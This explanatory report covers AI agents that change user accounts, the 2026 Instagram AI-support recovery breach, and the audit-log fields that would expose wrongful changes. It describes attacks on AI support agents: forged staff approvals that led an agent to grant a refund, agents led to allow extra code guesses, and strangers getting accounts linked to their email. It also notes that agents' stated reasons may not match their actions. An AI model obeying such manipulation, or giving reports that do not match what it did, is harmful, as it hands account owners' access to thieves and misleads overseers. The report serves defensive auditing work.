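# Logging account changes made by AI systems and detecting unusual ones

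## How AI systems come to change user accounts

An online account is a record that a service keeps about one user, together with the rules for who may use it. A few details in that record, including the email address, the password and the phone that receives login codes, determine who can get in. People have long changed these details themselves on a settings page or asked support staff to do it. AI systems now also replace email addresses, reset passwords, enrol login factors and assign roles on behalf of a company's support desk, a user or an administrator. An *AI-initiated change* is any change that an AI system requests or makes to an account's identifiers, login factors, recovery details, permissions or status.

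Most of these systems are agents, which are language models connected to tools. A tool is an ordinary software function, such as "send a reset link", that runs when the model's output calls for it. *When AI Agents Take Actions* (Willing, 2026) describes earlier support chatbots, which lacked such tools, as programs that gave scripted answers and never touched a user's account, so anyone who wanted to move money or change data went to a human support agent, who decided whether to allow it. An AI agent with account tools makes the change itself and, unless someone builds a separate check, also decides whether to allow it.

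### What decides who controls an account

An *identifier* is the name a service uses to find an account, such as a username, a customer number or, often, an email address. A *login factor* is something the user presents at sign-in, such as a password, a one-time code or a key stored on a phone. *Permissions* determine what someone signed in to the account can do. Company systems usually group them into roles, and an administrator's role typically includes permission to change other people's accounts. A *contact point* is an email address or phone number to which the service sends codes, reset links and notices.

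The remaining part is the *recovery flow*, the procedure for users who have lost their login factors. Services almost always need one because people forget passwords and lose, break or sell the phones that hold their credentials, as the identity-management association IDPro points out. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the usual methods in its authentication guideline, SP 800-63B-4. The user can present a recovery code saved earlier, receive a new code at a recovery address, get one through a trusted contact, or repeat part of the original identity check. The guideline also allows providers to use their own method after a documented risk analysis. Recovery by conversation with an AI system seems to fall under this last option.

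On many services, one email address identifies the account and receives its recovery codes and warnings, so whoever replaces that address takes over all three functions. In a hypothetical example, Maria's account has one email address, a phone number and a password, but no second login factor.

1. A stranger asks the service to replace Maria's email address with his own. The service sends a confirmation code to the new address, and he reads it back.
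2. He asks for a password reset. The link goes to the address now on file, which is his.
3. He sets a new password, signs in and removes Maria's phone number.
4. Maria tries to recover the account. The codes go to him.

This is an *account takeover*, in which someone other than the owner gains control of the account. Step 1 causes the damage, and the confirmation code doesn't prevent it because the code proves only that the stranger can read his own mail. NIST requires such a code before a provider accepts a new recovery address, on the assumption that the account's owner is adding it.

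If a thief gets that far, the guideline relies on notifying the account holder. Providers must support at least two notification addresses per account, write to all of them after a recovery (postal addresses are mostly exempt), and tell the recipient what to do if they did not request it. Maria had only one address, so the warning reaches only the thief unless the service also writes to her old address.

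These account changes can also happen without AI. NAAG's *Policy Letter to Meta on Account Takeover* (2024), from the association of US state attorneys general, quotes a Facebook user who found their email address changed and their phone number removed. The Instagram account recovery breach of April to May 2026 happened through an AI support tool, and reset links went directly to strangers' email addresses. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), the strangers could then log in only if the owner had not set up a second factor.

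### Whose authority the AI uses

The same account change can reach a service by four routes, which differ in who runs the AI and therefore in what the service can know about it.

| Route | Whose authority the change uses | What the service can see |
|---|---|---|
| Support agent, run by the service itself | The service's own power to edit accounts | The conversation, the tool calls and their results, but not who is typing |
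| Delegated agent, acting with a user's permission | The user's | The agent's name, if the permission carries one; otherwise an ordinary user session |
| Administrator's agent inside a company | The administrator's, or that of a standing account with broad rights | The account that made the change, but often not the employee whose request started it |
| Attacker's own AI, using the ordinary user interface | That of a stolen login, or whatever the recovery flow grants a stranger | Page requests and form entries that can look like a person's |

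AI support agents have the widest gap between what they can do and what the requester can do. A locked-out user has no access to the system, while the agent may be able to edit every account in it. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reports that Meta began rolling out a support agent that handles password resets for all Facebook and Instagram accounts in March 2026.

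With a delegated agent the gap is smaller, since the agent can do at most what its user can, but its actions are hard to tell apart from the user's. A user may give the agent a separate access token with the agent's name on it, or may let it operate a browser that is already signed in, which leaves the service no sign of an agent. The list of people and systems through which authority passed is the *delegation chain*. The agent's permissions also stay in place when someone else takes over the account. In *Hacking OpenAI*, three security researchers, Jaiswal, Pedhapati and Maini (2026), report that they got into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees in July 2026 and then used one employee's Codex, a coding agent, to propose a change in OpenAI's internal code repository. That was a code change, but they could have used an agent with access to account settings in the same way.

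AI agents inside companies often hold broad rights because they work across many systems. *AI Agents Are Becoming Privilege Escalation Paths* (2026) describes a personnel agent that creates and removes accounts in the company directory, in subscription software and on cloud platforms whenever the staff database changes. The security company AppOmni found a flaw in ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for internal IT requests. The flaw let an outsider who knew only an administrator's email address run an AI agent under that administrator's identity. According to CX Today's *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow's API and Agents*, the agent could create a user, assign the administrator role and reset the password. ServiceNow fixed the flaw in October 2025, a week after it was reported, and TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow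 user impersonation* said that nobody had seen it exploited.

An attacker's own AI is the hardest to recognise. If it fills in the same forms as everyone else, the service receives the same requests as it would from a person and may never learn that an AI was involved. *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds* (Paganini, 2026) reports that an attacker's AI agent broke into DIVD, a Dutch organisation that tracks security flaws, and gained full control of a system within seconds. The agent exploited two previously unknown flaws in helpdesk software, so the case is evidence that attackers' agents can take over systems, but only indirect evidence that they quietly change accounts through a settings page. Even so, the designer of a log cannot treat a missing AI label as proof that a human made the change.

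### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a *confused deputy* when a requester with less authority leads it to use its own authority on the requester's behalf. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which recounts a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so it had permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the write destroyed the billing records.

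The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user and its licence, and no way to specify which one to use for a given write. He rejects having the compiler check file names because the billing file was not the only sensitive one, and someone might have a legitimate reason to write to that directory. His remedy is the *capability*, a token that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A user without a token for the billing file would have none to pass to the compiler.

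A support agent can become a "confused deputy", a program tricked into misusing its authority, because it has a tool that can edit any account and the requester supplies the account name. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models make this problem worse. A model receives its developer's instructions and the requester's message as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing inside it enforces a boundary between the two. *Prompt injection* exploits this with text that the model treats as an instruction although it came from someone with no right to give one. Engineers fixed a similar weakness in databases by separating commands from data, but David C doubts that the same fix is possible for a model. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and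 puts most weight on safeguards outside it, because designers can reduce the risk but not remove it.

He also passes on a rule from a public exchange between two developers that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This is close to Hardy's remedy, and it works well for a signed-in user who wants a new phone number on their own account. It is harder to apply to account recovery, where the locked-out owner and the impostor both have no privileges and the agent exists to do what neither of them can. The change then has to be authorized by evidence of ownership, and ordinary code has to check that evidence, because a persuasive message can sway the model.

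### Three causes of a wrongful change

An AI system may change a user's account because someone has deceived it. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes De Ceukelaire's tests on such agents. It was published in September 2026 by Intigriti, a company that runs reward programmes for people who report security flaws. In one test, an email contained an approval that De Ceukelaire had written to look as if it had come earlier from staff at the company the agent served. The agent accepted it, and a refund of $4,200 followed.

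A fault in the code around the agent can produce the same outcome even when the model works correctly. In another of the tests, the code that authenticated an incoming email and the code that looked up the customer read different addresses from the same message, so the system approved the tester but opened the victim's account. Meta attributes the Instagram breach to a similar fault, a bug in a separate code path that left the requester's email address unchecked.

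The agent can also make the wrong change without an attacker being involved. Suppose a customer has a personal account and a family account, proves ownership of both, and asks for a new email address on the personal one. The agent calls the right tool with the wrong account number and changes the address on the family account, so the rest of the family stops receiving verification codes.

These causes can combine. In the ServiceNow case, faulty code gave the outsider an administrator's identity, and the agent then followed instructions that appeared to come from an administrator.

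De Ceukelaire's tests earned more than $50,000 in rewards over a few weekends. Some of the agents failed to check that the person writing owned the account, and one that required an emailed code before changing a phone number could be led to allow extra guesses. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* reports a similar claim by the security firm Rein Security about an unnamed retailer. The weakness therefore exists at more than one company, but how common it is remains unknown, because Ayoub and De Ceukelaire don't say how many companies were tested, reward hunters get paid for successes, and Rein has products to sell.

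### What the records contain

An *audit log* is the lasting record of who changed what, when, by what authority and with what result. Many real logs contain less. The glossary entry NIST's *audit log* asks only for a chronological record of system activities, including accesses and operations, and a log that satisfies it might hold this line (invented) for Maria's account:

`09:14:07  support-agent  replace-email  account 4471  success`

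All three causes produce that log line. A deceived agent has valid credentials and uses a tool it is allowed to use. When the surrounding code skips a check, the log has no entry for the check, and the change that should have failed appears as a success. After an honest mistake, the customer is genuine, the tool is permitted and the account number exists, but the account belongs to someone else. A log on Tymshare's computer would likewise have shown a licensed program writing to its own directory.

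To tell the causes apart, an investigator needs to know what happened before the change. An *agent trace* is the ordered record of an AI system's inputs, tool calls and results in one session, and it would contain the forged approval or the mistaken account number. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input, output and tool use. He adds that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed calls may reveal it early. But the service holds traces only for the agents it runs. The user or the agent's supplier holds the trace for a delegated agent, and the attacker holds the trace for an attacker's AI.

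*Anomaly detection* works on quantities and patterns. Abnormal AI's *Anomaly Detection* quotes the formal NIST definition, which amounts to comparing observed events with a definition of normal activity to find significant deviations. The normal level or pattern is the *baseline*. Suppose the support agent at an invented service, the *example service*, makes 100,000 account changes a day, 200 of which send a reset link to an address new to the account. If 900 such links go out one Friday, the count alone is reason to look. But if the stranger who wants Maria's account is the only thief that day, the count rises only to 201, which is too close to the baseline to stand out.

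## The Instagram account recovery breach of 2026

In April and May 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts by asking an AI support tool for help with logins they claimed to have lost. Meta, which owns Instagram, puts the number of accounts at no more than 20,225. The public record consists mainly of a short letter by a Meta lawyer, press reports and the attackers' videos, which differ on what the tool did.

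### From the launch to the shutdown

Meta previewed its AI support assistant in December 2025. In *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), the company claimed that new account hacks had fallen by more than 30% in a year. It also claimed that owners' success rate in recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30% in the US and Canada, and gave AI part of the credit.

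The rollout began on 19 March 2026. Meta (2026) promised that the assistant would usually respond in under five seconds. The launch was narrower than much of the later coverage suggests. The assistant would reset passwords and change settings on Facebook first and on Instagram later. Help for people who could not log in to either service would start with "select cases" in the US and Canada.

In the same announcement, Meta said that an AI system had stopped an account takeover in an early test by combining a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which would have looked harmless to a human reviewer. The Decoder later presented this as a selling point of the support AI, but Meta was describing a separate group of systems for content enforcement. Meta has not disclosed whether those systems also monitored accounts that had just gone through AI-assisted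 recovery.

The breach began on 17 April, according to Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). It drew wide attention only at the end of May, when attackers posted pro-Iranian images on the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force (Krebs on Security, 2026). 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* also lists the cosmetics retailer Sephora among the victims. Meta confirmed that the Obama White House account had been hacked but disputed that the attackers had used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

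The attackers' known motives were mostly commercial. Short usernames from Instagram's early days sell for large sums, and the group behind the defacements claimed to have taken usernames worth more than half a million dollars in total. Sellers advertised stolen names on the messaging service Telegram, where instructions for the attack were spreading by 31 May. Meta says it discovered the exploitation and shut the tool down that day. Its spokesman Andy Stone said on 1 June that the issue was resolved, and the company wrote to state attorneys general on 5 June.

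### How a reset link reached the wrong person

Meta's letter is about High Touch Support (HTS), which the company describes as an AI-assisted recovery system for locked-out users. Press reports refer instead to the Meta AI support assistant. Meta does not explain in the letter how the two are related, but in the videos the attackers reach the recovery function through the assistant's chat.

From Meta's description, the tool should have handled a request in three steps:

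1. The requester names an account, supplies an email address and asks for a password reset link.
2. The system compares the supplied address with the one on the account.
3. If they match, the link goes out. If they don't, the system rejects the request.

Because of the bug in the separate code path, the comparison in step 2 did not stop the link from going to an address that had never belonged to the account. The intended design would never send such a link, so a fixed rule outside the faulty code that compared the two addresses each time a link went out would have caught the first one.

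Meta maintains that the tool itself "worked properly and functioned as intended". That is a fair description of the language model if its only task was to pass on the request, but it is a less fair description of the service, because account recovery relies on the identity check to keep strangers out.

The attackers' video shows a different request. In the message that 404 Media published, the attacker gives the target's username and an email address, and writes "Just link my new email address." According to TechCrunch's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by tricking Meta AI support chatbot* (2026), the chatbot then sends a verification code to the new address, the attacker types the code into the chat, and a button for resetting the password appears. The mailbox shown in the video was open to the public, and TechCrunch found that it had received the code. TechCrunch's follow-up, *Instagram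 is alerting users who were targeted by hackers* (2026), reports that no Meta employee or contractor took part in the chat.

| | Meta's letter | The attackers' video |
|---|---|---|
| What the requester asks for | A reset link, sent to an address he supplies | A new email address on the account |
| What the tool sends him | The reset link | A verification code, then a way to reset the password |
| What happens to the contact point on file | Meta mentions no change | The attacker's address joins or replaces it |
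| Where the fault lies | Code that failed to compare two addresses | A chatbot that links an address without proof of ownership |

The two versions can both be true. The chatbot may have passed the new address to a function that should have rejected it, and the verification code may have been one more step before the reset. In that case the attacker did not need to persuade the model of anything. The CyberSec Guru's *The Meta AI exploit*, a blog post that several outlets relied on, classifies the attack as prompt injection, but the published message is an ordinary support request from someone who did not own the account, with no disguised instruction and no attempt to argue past a refusal.

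Making the model impossible to persuade would not have prevented this breach if the code behind it still accepted any address. In general, though, chatbots may well be as open to persuasion as human support staff, as Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs on Security.

The two versions would leave different evidence in an audit log. In Meta's version, the suspicious event is a reset link sent to an unfamiliar address. In the press version, a contact point changes first, and the reset link then goes to the new address, which is by then on file. A check made only at the reset would miss the second sequence, just as it would have missed the thief who had already replaced Maria's address.

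### How many accounts

The total of 20,225 comes from the Maine listing, which also gives 30 people in that state. In its letter to Nebraska, Meta reports 37 users there. It counts people whose password someone had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication (a second login factor in addition to the password), and whose account an unauthorized person had "likely" accessed. Meta calls this figure an upper bound because some of those logins may have come from the real owners. SecurityWeek applies the same caveat to the national filing's total.

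Other outlets reported Meta's upper limit as a minimum. This week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, the first report of the Maine filing, gave the figure as "at least 20,225". The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* uses both "at least" and "upper bound" for the same number. Meta's wording supports only "upper bound", and only for accounts that meet its definition. The count excludes people who were attacked but kept the attacker out with a second factor.

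According to Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts*, the New York Times reported that the flaw affected around 34,000 users, of whom roughly 20,000 had their accounts compromised. Some of those affected but not compromised may have been owners with two-factor authentication, whose old passwords stopped working even though the attacker never got in. But according to the same report, thousands more people lost their usernames or temporarily lost control of their profiles. A changed username is hard to explain without a successful login, so the two sets of figures are not fully consistent.

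It is also unclear which countries the total covers. ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) describes them all as American users, but the Maine listing counts "persons affected" without naming a country. Maine and Nebraska have about 0.4% and 0.6% of the US population, so an even spread of 20,225 Americans would put roughly 80 people in Maine and 120 in Nebraska, but Meta reported 30 and 37. This rough comparison suggests that many of the victims lived abroad, although attackers who pick valuable usernames don't choose their targets evenly.

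The takeovers averaged about 450 accounts a day over the 45 days from 17 April through 31 May. Meta has not published daily numbers, and the number on any given day could have been far from this average. If, hypothetically, half of the takeovers came in the last three days, after the instructions had spread, the rate would have been about 240 a day for the first six weeks and about 3,400 a day at the end. A detector designed to flag sudden jumps might have missed the first six weeks of takeovers entirely and caught the later ones within hours.

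### When it started and when it stopped

Meta listed only one date for the breach, 17 April. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) says unauthorized access may have begun that day. The date could instead be when the faulty code went live. If the first illegitimate reset happened on 17 April and Meta's discovery on 31 May counts as the alert, the detection delay was 44 days.

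Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* reports 404 Media's finding that Telegram users had discussed the weakness since March. The Decoder dates the first mention to late March, within two weeks of the assistant's launch. Outsiders may therefore have been probing the recovery flow for about three weeks before the first takeover that Meta acknowledges. The messages aren't evidence that the method worked, so they don't contradict Meta's date.

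The date of the repair is also in dispute. The CyberSec Guru reports that Meta pushed an emergency fix late on Friday 29 May, but Meta says it discovered the problem on 31 May. Meta's date is better supported. The blog quotes a Meta spokesperson on the fix, but the quotation is nearly identical to a statement Instagram made in January about a different fault, which let outsiders trigger unwanted reset emails. *Meta fixes Instagram password reset flaw, denies data breach* (Paganini, 2026) quoted that statement at the time, so the blog may have mistaken it for a comment on the May incident.

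On Tuesday 2 June, after Stone's announcement, more users reported losing their accounts, and TechCrunch saw members of a Telegram channel claim that the method still worked while they offered usernames for sale. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reports that other Telegram users claimed Meta had only removed the "Get Support" button and that scripts could still reach the function behind it. In its letter, however, Meta says it removed the vulnerable code path from production and cancelled every outstanding link that the path had generated.

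Some of these reports could have other explanations. Sellers could still have been offering accounts stolen before the shutdown, and they benefit from appearing to have a working method. Meta was also sending password reset notices to account owners as part of the clean-up, which worried users could have mistaken for another attack. Attackers may also have been using a different weakness. The CyberSec Guru describes two, including one that uses Facebook's recovery flow, but gives little evidence for either.

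### The checks that failed and the one that held

A login from an unusual place is one of the most common warning signs of a takeover, and when Meta previewed the assistant, it advertised its ability to recognise familiar locations. The attackers used a VPN, which routes a user's traffic through a computer somewhere else, to appear to be in or near the target's home town. Lists of account owners' home cities were available online, according to Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026), and Instagram's systems raised no flag when the regions matched. Meta has not confirmed the VPN step, but TechCrunch, Krebs and Malwarebytes all describe it, and it appears in the attackers' own instructions.

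The first sign of the takeover that Meta's enforcement AI had caught in testing was a new location. Without that sign, a similar system would have had only a password change and perhaps some profile edits as evidence, and these also occur when a locked-out owner recovers an account.

Meta may have checked some requests more strictly. The CyberSec Guru, a blog, reports that when Meta demanded proof of identity, attackers used AI to turn the victim's public photos into short selfie videos, which passed the check. Malwarebytes and The Decoder repeat the claim, but The Decoder cites the blog, so it may have only one source.

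Two-factor authentication is the most disputed safeguard. Meta maintains that it blocked the attack. The attackers who released the video also said that the exploit failed against any account with a second factor, and Krebs on Security concluded that even a code sent by text message would probably have stopped it. But The CyberSec Guru, The Decoder and Engadget all reported that the attack got past two-factor authentication, and CPO Magazine cites victims who said the same. The security researcher Jane Manchun Wong said that she lost a secondary account with a four-letter username even though it had two-factor authentication turned on.

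Meta and the attackers are the more credible sources here because they agree despite having opposing interests. Attackers who sell stolen accounts gain nothing by understating what they can do. The disagreement may also come partly from the word "bypass". The tool bypassed two-factor authentication in the sense that it could change a password without asking for the second factor, but Instagram still asked for that factor at the next login. Wong's case remains unexplained, and she may have been the victim of another method. If some accounts with two-factor authentication were taken over, Meta's total would miss them because it excludes everyone who had it enabled.

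### Repairs, notices and the tool's later status

Besides shutting down the tool and cancelling the links, Meta put every potentially affected account behind a security checkpoint that required users to authenticate again. It told the owners to reset their passwords. It promised to repair the address comparison and review similar recovery flows on its other platforms before any relaunch. Meta did not mention logging or monitoring in either commitment.

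Some owners received warnings of suspicious activity within days. Formal notices followed on 19 June, according to the Maine listing, nearly three weeks after the discovery. Victims told 404 Media that they had no way to take their problem to a human, and one user quoted by CPO Magazine spent six hours trying. Complaints from locked-out owners are among the few signals that don't depend on the service's own logs, and a support system without human staff can easily miss them.

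The New York Times report is the only later account from inside Meta. According to Android Authority's summary of it, internal documents describe the recovery function as an experiment. Android Authority also reports that Meta paused the function while continuing its wider AI support programme, and that employees were already discussing how to handle similar breaches. No regulator or court is known to have published findings. ClassActionU, a legal marketing site, announced an "investigation" of the breach, but this is not a lawsuit.

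It is unclear whether Meta has relaunched the recovery function. On 21 September 2026, Meta's product page still listed password resets and help with regaining an account, including for logged-out users in some cases in the US and Canada. The wording closely follows the March announcement and does not mention the breach, so the page may be out of date.

### What Meta has not disclosed

Meta has not published what HTS recorded about each request, whether any alert fired between 17 April and 31 May, or how the company discovered the exploitation. It did so on the day the instructions spread on Telegram, after prominent account owners had begun to complain in public, so outside reports may have prompted the discovery. An internal alert about a surge in resets could also explain the timing.

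What the owners saw is also unclear. TechCrunch quotes Wong, who noticed reset attempts throughout the day before she spoke out. The CyberSec Guru reports that the account's registered contact received no request for confirmation. Both reports could be right if Instagram sent notices that didn't require a reply.

During the clean-up, Meta was able to cancel the reset links that came from the faulty path, so it could tell them apart from other reset links. It could also select accounts by the origin of the reset, the absence of a second factor and signs of a later login, though it may have assembled that information only after 31 May. It apparently could not distinguish every thief from every owner. An owner who had lost access to an old mailbox and typed in a new address would have left much the same entries as a stranger, which is probably why Meta could offer only an upper bound.

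## What each log entry should record

A full log entry can show what the requester had proved about the account, which component accepted the proof and which rule allowed the change. Even so, it can't always show whether the requester was a locked-out owner or a thief.

Ordinary application logs rarely contain this. *Why AI agent audit logs are different from application logs* (2026), a blog post by WorkOS, which sells audit logging, compares a typical log entry with a fuller one for an AI agent that reads a document. The typical entry has a time, a short message, the document, the user and how long the request took. The fuller one adds the agent's own identity, its permissions, the person who approved the session, the tool and its arguments, and the delegation chain. Even the fuller entry has no proof of ownership, and it has no old or new value because reading a document changes nothing.

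An entry for an account change needs both, along with fields for who acted and on whose behalf. For example, Snowflake's *ACCESS_HISTORY view* (2026) has a column that lists the agents behind each data access.

### The change itself

**Time and identifier.** Each entry needs the time when the change took effect and the time when the log received it. Ping Identity's *Audit Reporting Events* lists a creation time and a recording time for the events of its login service. The order of changes matters because a thief replaces the email address before requesting a password reset. If the two entries come from servers whose clocks disagree by a minute, the reset can appear to come first, as if the link had gone to the owner's original address. The times need fractions of a second because a script can make both requests within a second. Each entry also needs a unique identifier so that an investigator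 can tell two resets from one reset that the logging software wrote twice.

**Account affected.** Each entry should identify the account by a permanent internal number, because attackers change email addresses and usernames. If the log files entries by email address, Maria's history ends when the thief replaces her address. The reset is then filed under the thief's address, and a search for Maria won't find it.

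**Attribute changed.** The entry should record which attribute the agent changed and whether the agent added, replaced or removed it. If every edit is logged as "profile updated", a reviewer can't tell a new recovery phone from thousands of new profile photos. Google's *User Accounts Audit Activity Events* has separate event names for enrolling in two-step verification, disabling it and changing a password. The log should distinguish adding from replacing because an owner whose old address still works may not notice an extra one.

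Each entry should record the **old and new value** of the changed detail. With these, an investigator can work out where a verification code or reset link would have been sent at any given time, and staff can restore the owner's details. Without them, a stranger's email address could be added to forty accounts and each entry would look like an ordinary change, with nothing to show that the address was the same.

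Full addresses make the log itself worth stealing, so a service may prefer to store a *keyed hash*. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length, always the same string for the same text, and there is no practical way to run it backwards. An ordinary hash protects contact points badly. Someone who steals the log can hash a list of known email addresses, or all ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, and look for matches. A keyed hash mixes in a secret:

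`h = HMAC(k, v)`

Here *v* is the address, *k* is a key that the service keeps outside the log, and HMAC is a standard method for combining them. The same address always gives the same *h*, so an analyst can find every account where that address was used. Someone who steals the log but not the key can't test guesses about which address produced a given *h*.

The service has to write each address in one standard form before hashing it, because a stray capital letter changes the hash. It should also store a key version, because the same address produces a different hash when the key changes. Hashes also hide similarities between addresses, so it may be worth recording the mail domain in its own field. To restore Maria's address, the service needs the original, which it must keep elsewhere in encrypted form. For a password, the entry should record only that it changed, and never the old or new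 password, even as a hash.

### The system that made the change

Each entry should record the **tool** that made the change, the **code path** by which the request reached that tool, and the **version** (build) of the software. Meta's missing address check was in a separate code path, so a log with only the tool's name could have shown the same reset tool for sound and faulty requests. The version also helps an investigator date a fault by finding the first entry from the faulty build.

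The tool should log the arguments it received, regardless of what the agent reports. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) applies this rule to every tool or service an agent calls. The paper is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and has no official standing yet. The rule also helps catch honest mistakes. An agent that confuses a customer's personal and family accounts may pass the wrong number to the tool but name the right account in its report.

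**Model and configuration version.** The configuration covers the agent's instructions, the tools it may call and the limits on them. An investigator needs both the model and configuration versions to find out why an agent accepted a request that it had refused the day before. Without them, an employee could loosen the agent's instructions for an hour, take over a few accounts and restore the old text without the log showing the change. A hash of the instructions is enough to show that they changed, and WorkOS suggests adding prompt hashes to a basic log. Even with both versions, an investigator may be unable to reproduce a decision, because model output is usually partly random.

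The **session identifier** links the entry to the agent trace and to every other change made in the same conversation. Without it, if one stranger requests changes to thirty accounts in a single chat, they look like requests from thirty customers. Ping Identity has a session identifier and a separate correlation identifier. Correlation identifiers usually link the records of one request across several systems. In Kuehlewind and Birkholz's sample records, each record also holds the identifier of the record that led to it, so an auditor can trace a tool call back to the prompt behind it.

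**Network and device data.** Each entry should record the requester's network address, the browser or app, and whether that device has used the account before. When a support agent makes the change, the account database receives the request from the agent's server. Unless the chat software passes on the requester's address, every entry will show the server's address instead, and reviewers won't be able to see that one person opened fifty chats from the same laptop. Location is weaker evidence than the device's history because a VPN can disguise it, as the Instagram attackers reportedly did to appear near the owner's home.

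The **result** should come from the system that holds the account. A tool call can time out after the database has made the change. The agent then reports a failure, and a log that copies its report hides a successful takeover. For a reset, the log should record separately whether the link was created, delivered and used, rather than a single "success". To estimate how many accounts the attackers had entered, Meta had to know which resets were followed by a login.

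### Evidence of ownership

The fields so far describe a change but don't show whether the requester was entitled to it. The entry also needs to record what proof the service required, what proof the requester gave, which component checked that proof, and whether the new contact point had ever belonged to the account.

A log may reduce all of this to a flag such as "verification passed", which can be accurate but misleading. A stranger who reads back a code sent to his own address has proved that he controls that mailbox, but not that he controls Maria's account. The log would show the same flag if Maria added a new address of her own.

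Other kinds of proof leave different gaps, so the entry has to record which kind the service accepted.

| Proof given | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Code sent to the requester's new address | The requester can read mail there | Whether the requester owns the account |
| Code sent to an address on file for years | The requester can read mail at the owner's address | Whether a thief has taken over that mailbox |
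| Recovery code saved earlier | The requester has the code | Whether the requester stole it |
| Selfie video | The face resembles photos of the owner | Whether someone generated the video from those photos |
| Staff approval quoted in a message | The requester can write or copy such a text | Whether any employee approved the change |

**Proof required and proof given** belong in separate fields because a difference between them points to a fault or a deception. Suppose the rule required a code sent to an address already on file, but the requester supplied a code sent to a new address. Either the software didn't compare the addresses or the agent made an exception. If the log records only the proof given, an investigator has to look up that day's rule to notice the problem.

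The entry should record the type of proof given, the keyed hash of the address that received the code, the time and the number of tries. It should leave out the code and any identity document, because a thief could use them. It should also record which account the proof relates to. In one of De Ceukelaire's tests, the system authenticated his own email address and then opened the victim's account. A log that stored only "sender authenticated" would have shown nothing unusual.

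Each entry should record **who or what checked the proof**, whether ordinary code, the language model or an employee. If code compared two addresses and the log holds their hashes, an investigator can repeat the comparison on every past entry in one search. If the model judged a message convincing, there is no comparison to repeat, so someone has to review the other changes the model allowed on the same grounds. Without this field, a forged staff approval that the model accepted looks the same in the log as an approval that the staff system confirmed.

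The outcome of the check needs at least four values: passed, failed, not run and error. A component that never ran can't write a log entry, so the function that edits the account should write the evidence fields and enter "not run" when it receives no result. Kuehlewind and Birkholz make a similar proposal for signed statements about the software environment that produced a record. In their proposal, an audit record can include the fact that a statement is missing.

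Each entry should record **whether the new contact point had ever belonged to the account**. This field is simple to fill, and if Meta's description of the Instagram breach is accurate, it would have exposed every illegitimate link. The service has to check the account's full history before it makes the change. If it checks only the current record, an address added 41 seconds earlier will count as already on file, so recording the date the address was added is more useful than recording a yes or no.

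This field alone can't identify a thief. People who lose a mailbox need to use an address that is new to the service, and the support agent at the example service sends 200 reset links a day to such addresses. An old address isn't necessarily safe either, since it may belong to a former partner or to someone who sold the account. The entry should show when the address was added to the account and when it was removed.

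### The decision and the agent's reason for it

The *policy* field records the name and version of the rule the service applied. Without it, an investigator can't tell whether a change broke the rules or was allowed by a rule that was too weak. The *verdict* field records whether the service allowed the change, refused it, delayed it or passed it to a person.

Each entry should record the verdict separately from the result because the two can differ. If a change succeeds after a refusal, some later step failed to enforce the refusal. That may have happened at Meta, if the comparison ran and nothing acted on the mismatch. If the log recorded only the result, the bypassed refusal would look like an ordinary reset.

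If a person approved the change, the entry should identify that person. In the example from WorkOS, the approver is the user who owns the session, which makes sense when someone lets an agent read their own documents. In account recovery, the requester's identity is in doubt, so their approval adds nothing. The approver field should instead hold an employee's identifier, taken from the system where the employee signed in to approve the change. A forged approval in an email, like the one in De Ceukelaire's refund test, would then leave the field empty. The entry should also record what the employee saw, because someone who read only the agent's summary had no independent view of the request.

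Kuehlewind and Birkholz record an approval as a transition between two sets of permissions. In their example, an agent that could only read a calendar can also write to it after the user agrees. An auditor can follow these records in order to reconstruct which permissions an agent held at any moment.

Many agents can also write a sentence explaining each action, which is worth storing because it can help an investigator find the right part of the agent trace. If the agent wrote that staff had approved the change by email, the investigator can look for the email.

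The sentence may not reflect why the agent acted, because a language model generates an explanation as it generates any other text, and nothing ensures that the explanation matches the computation that led to the tool call. An attacker can also supply the wording, since the explanation may well repeat a phrase such as "identity already confirmed" from a message. Even an accurate reason can be useless as evidence, because "the user entered the code we sent" is true of both Maria and the thief. The log should label this field as the agent's own statement, and no component should treat it as proof of ownership.

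### Refused and failed attempts

A log that records only completed changes misses an attacker's preparation, such as failed guesses at a code. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe an agent that could be led to allow extra guesses at an emailed code. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so three guesses have a 3 in 1,000,000 chance of success. With 5,000 different guesses the chance rises to 1 in 200, and an attacker who tries this on 200 accounts can expect to get into about one of them. A log of successes would contain only that one correct code and omit nearly a million wrong guesses.

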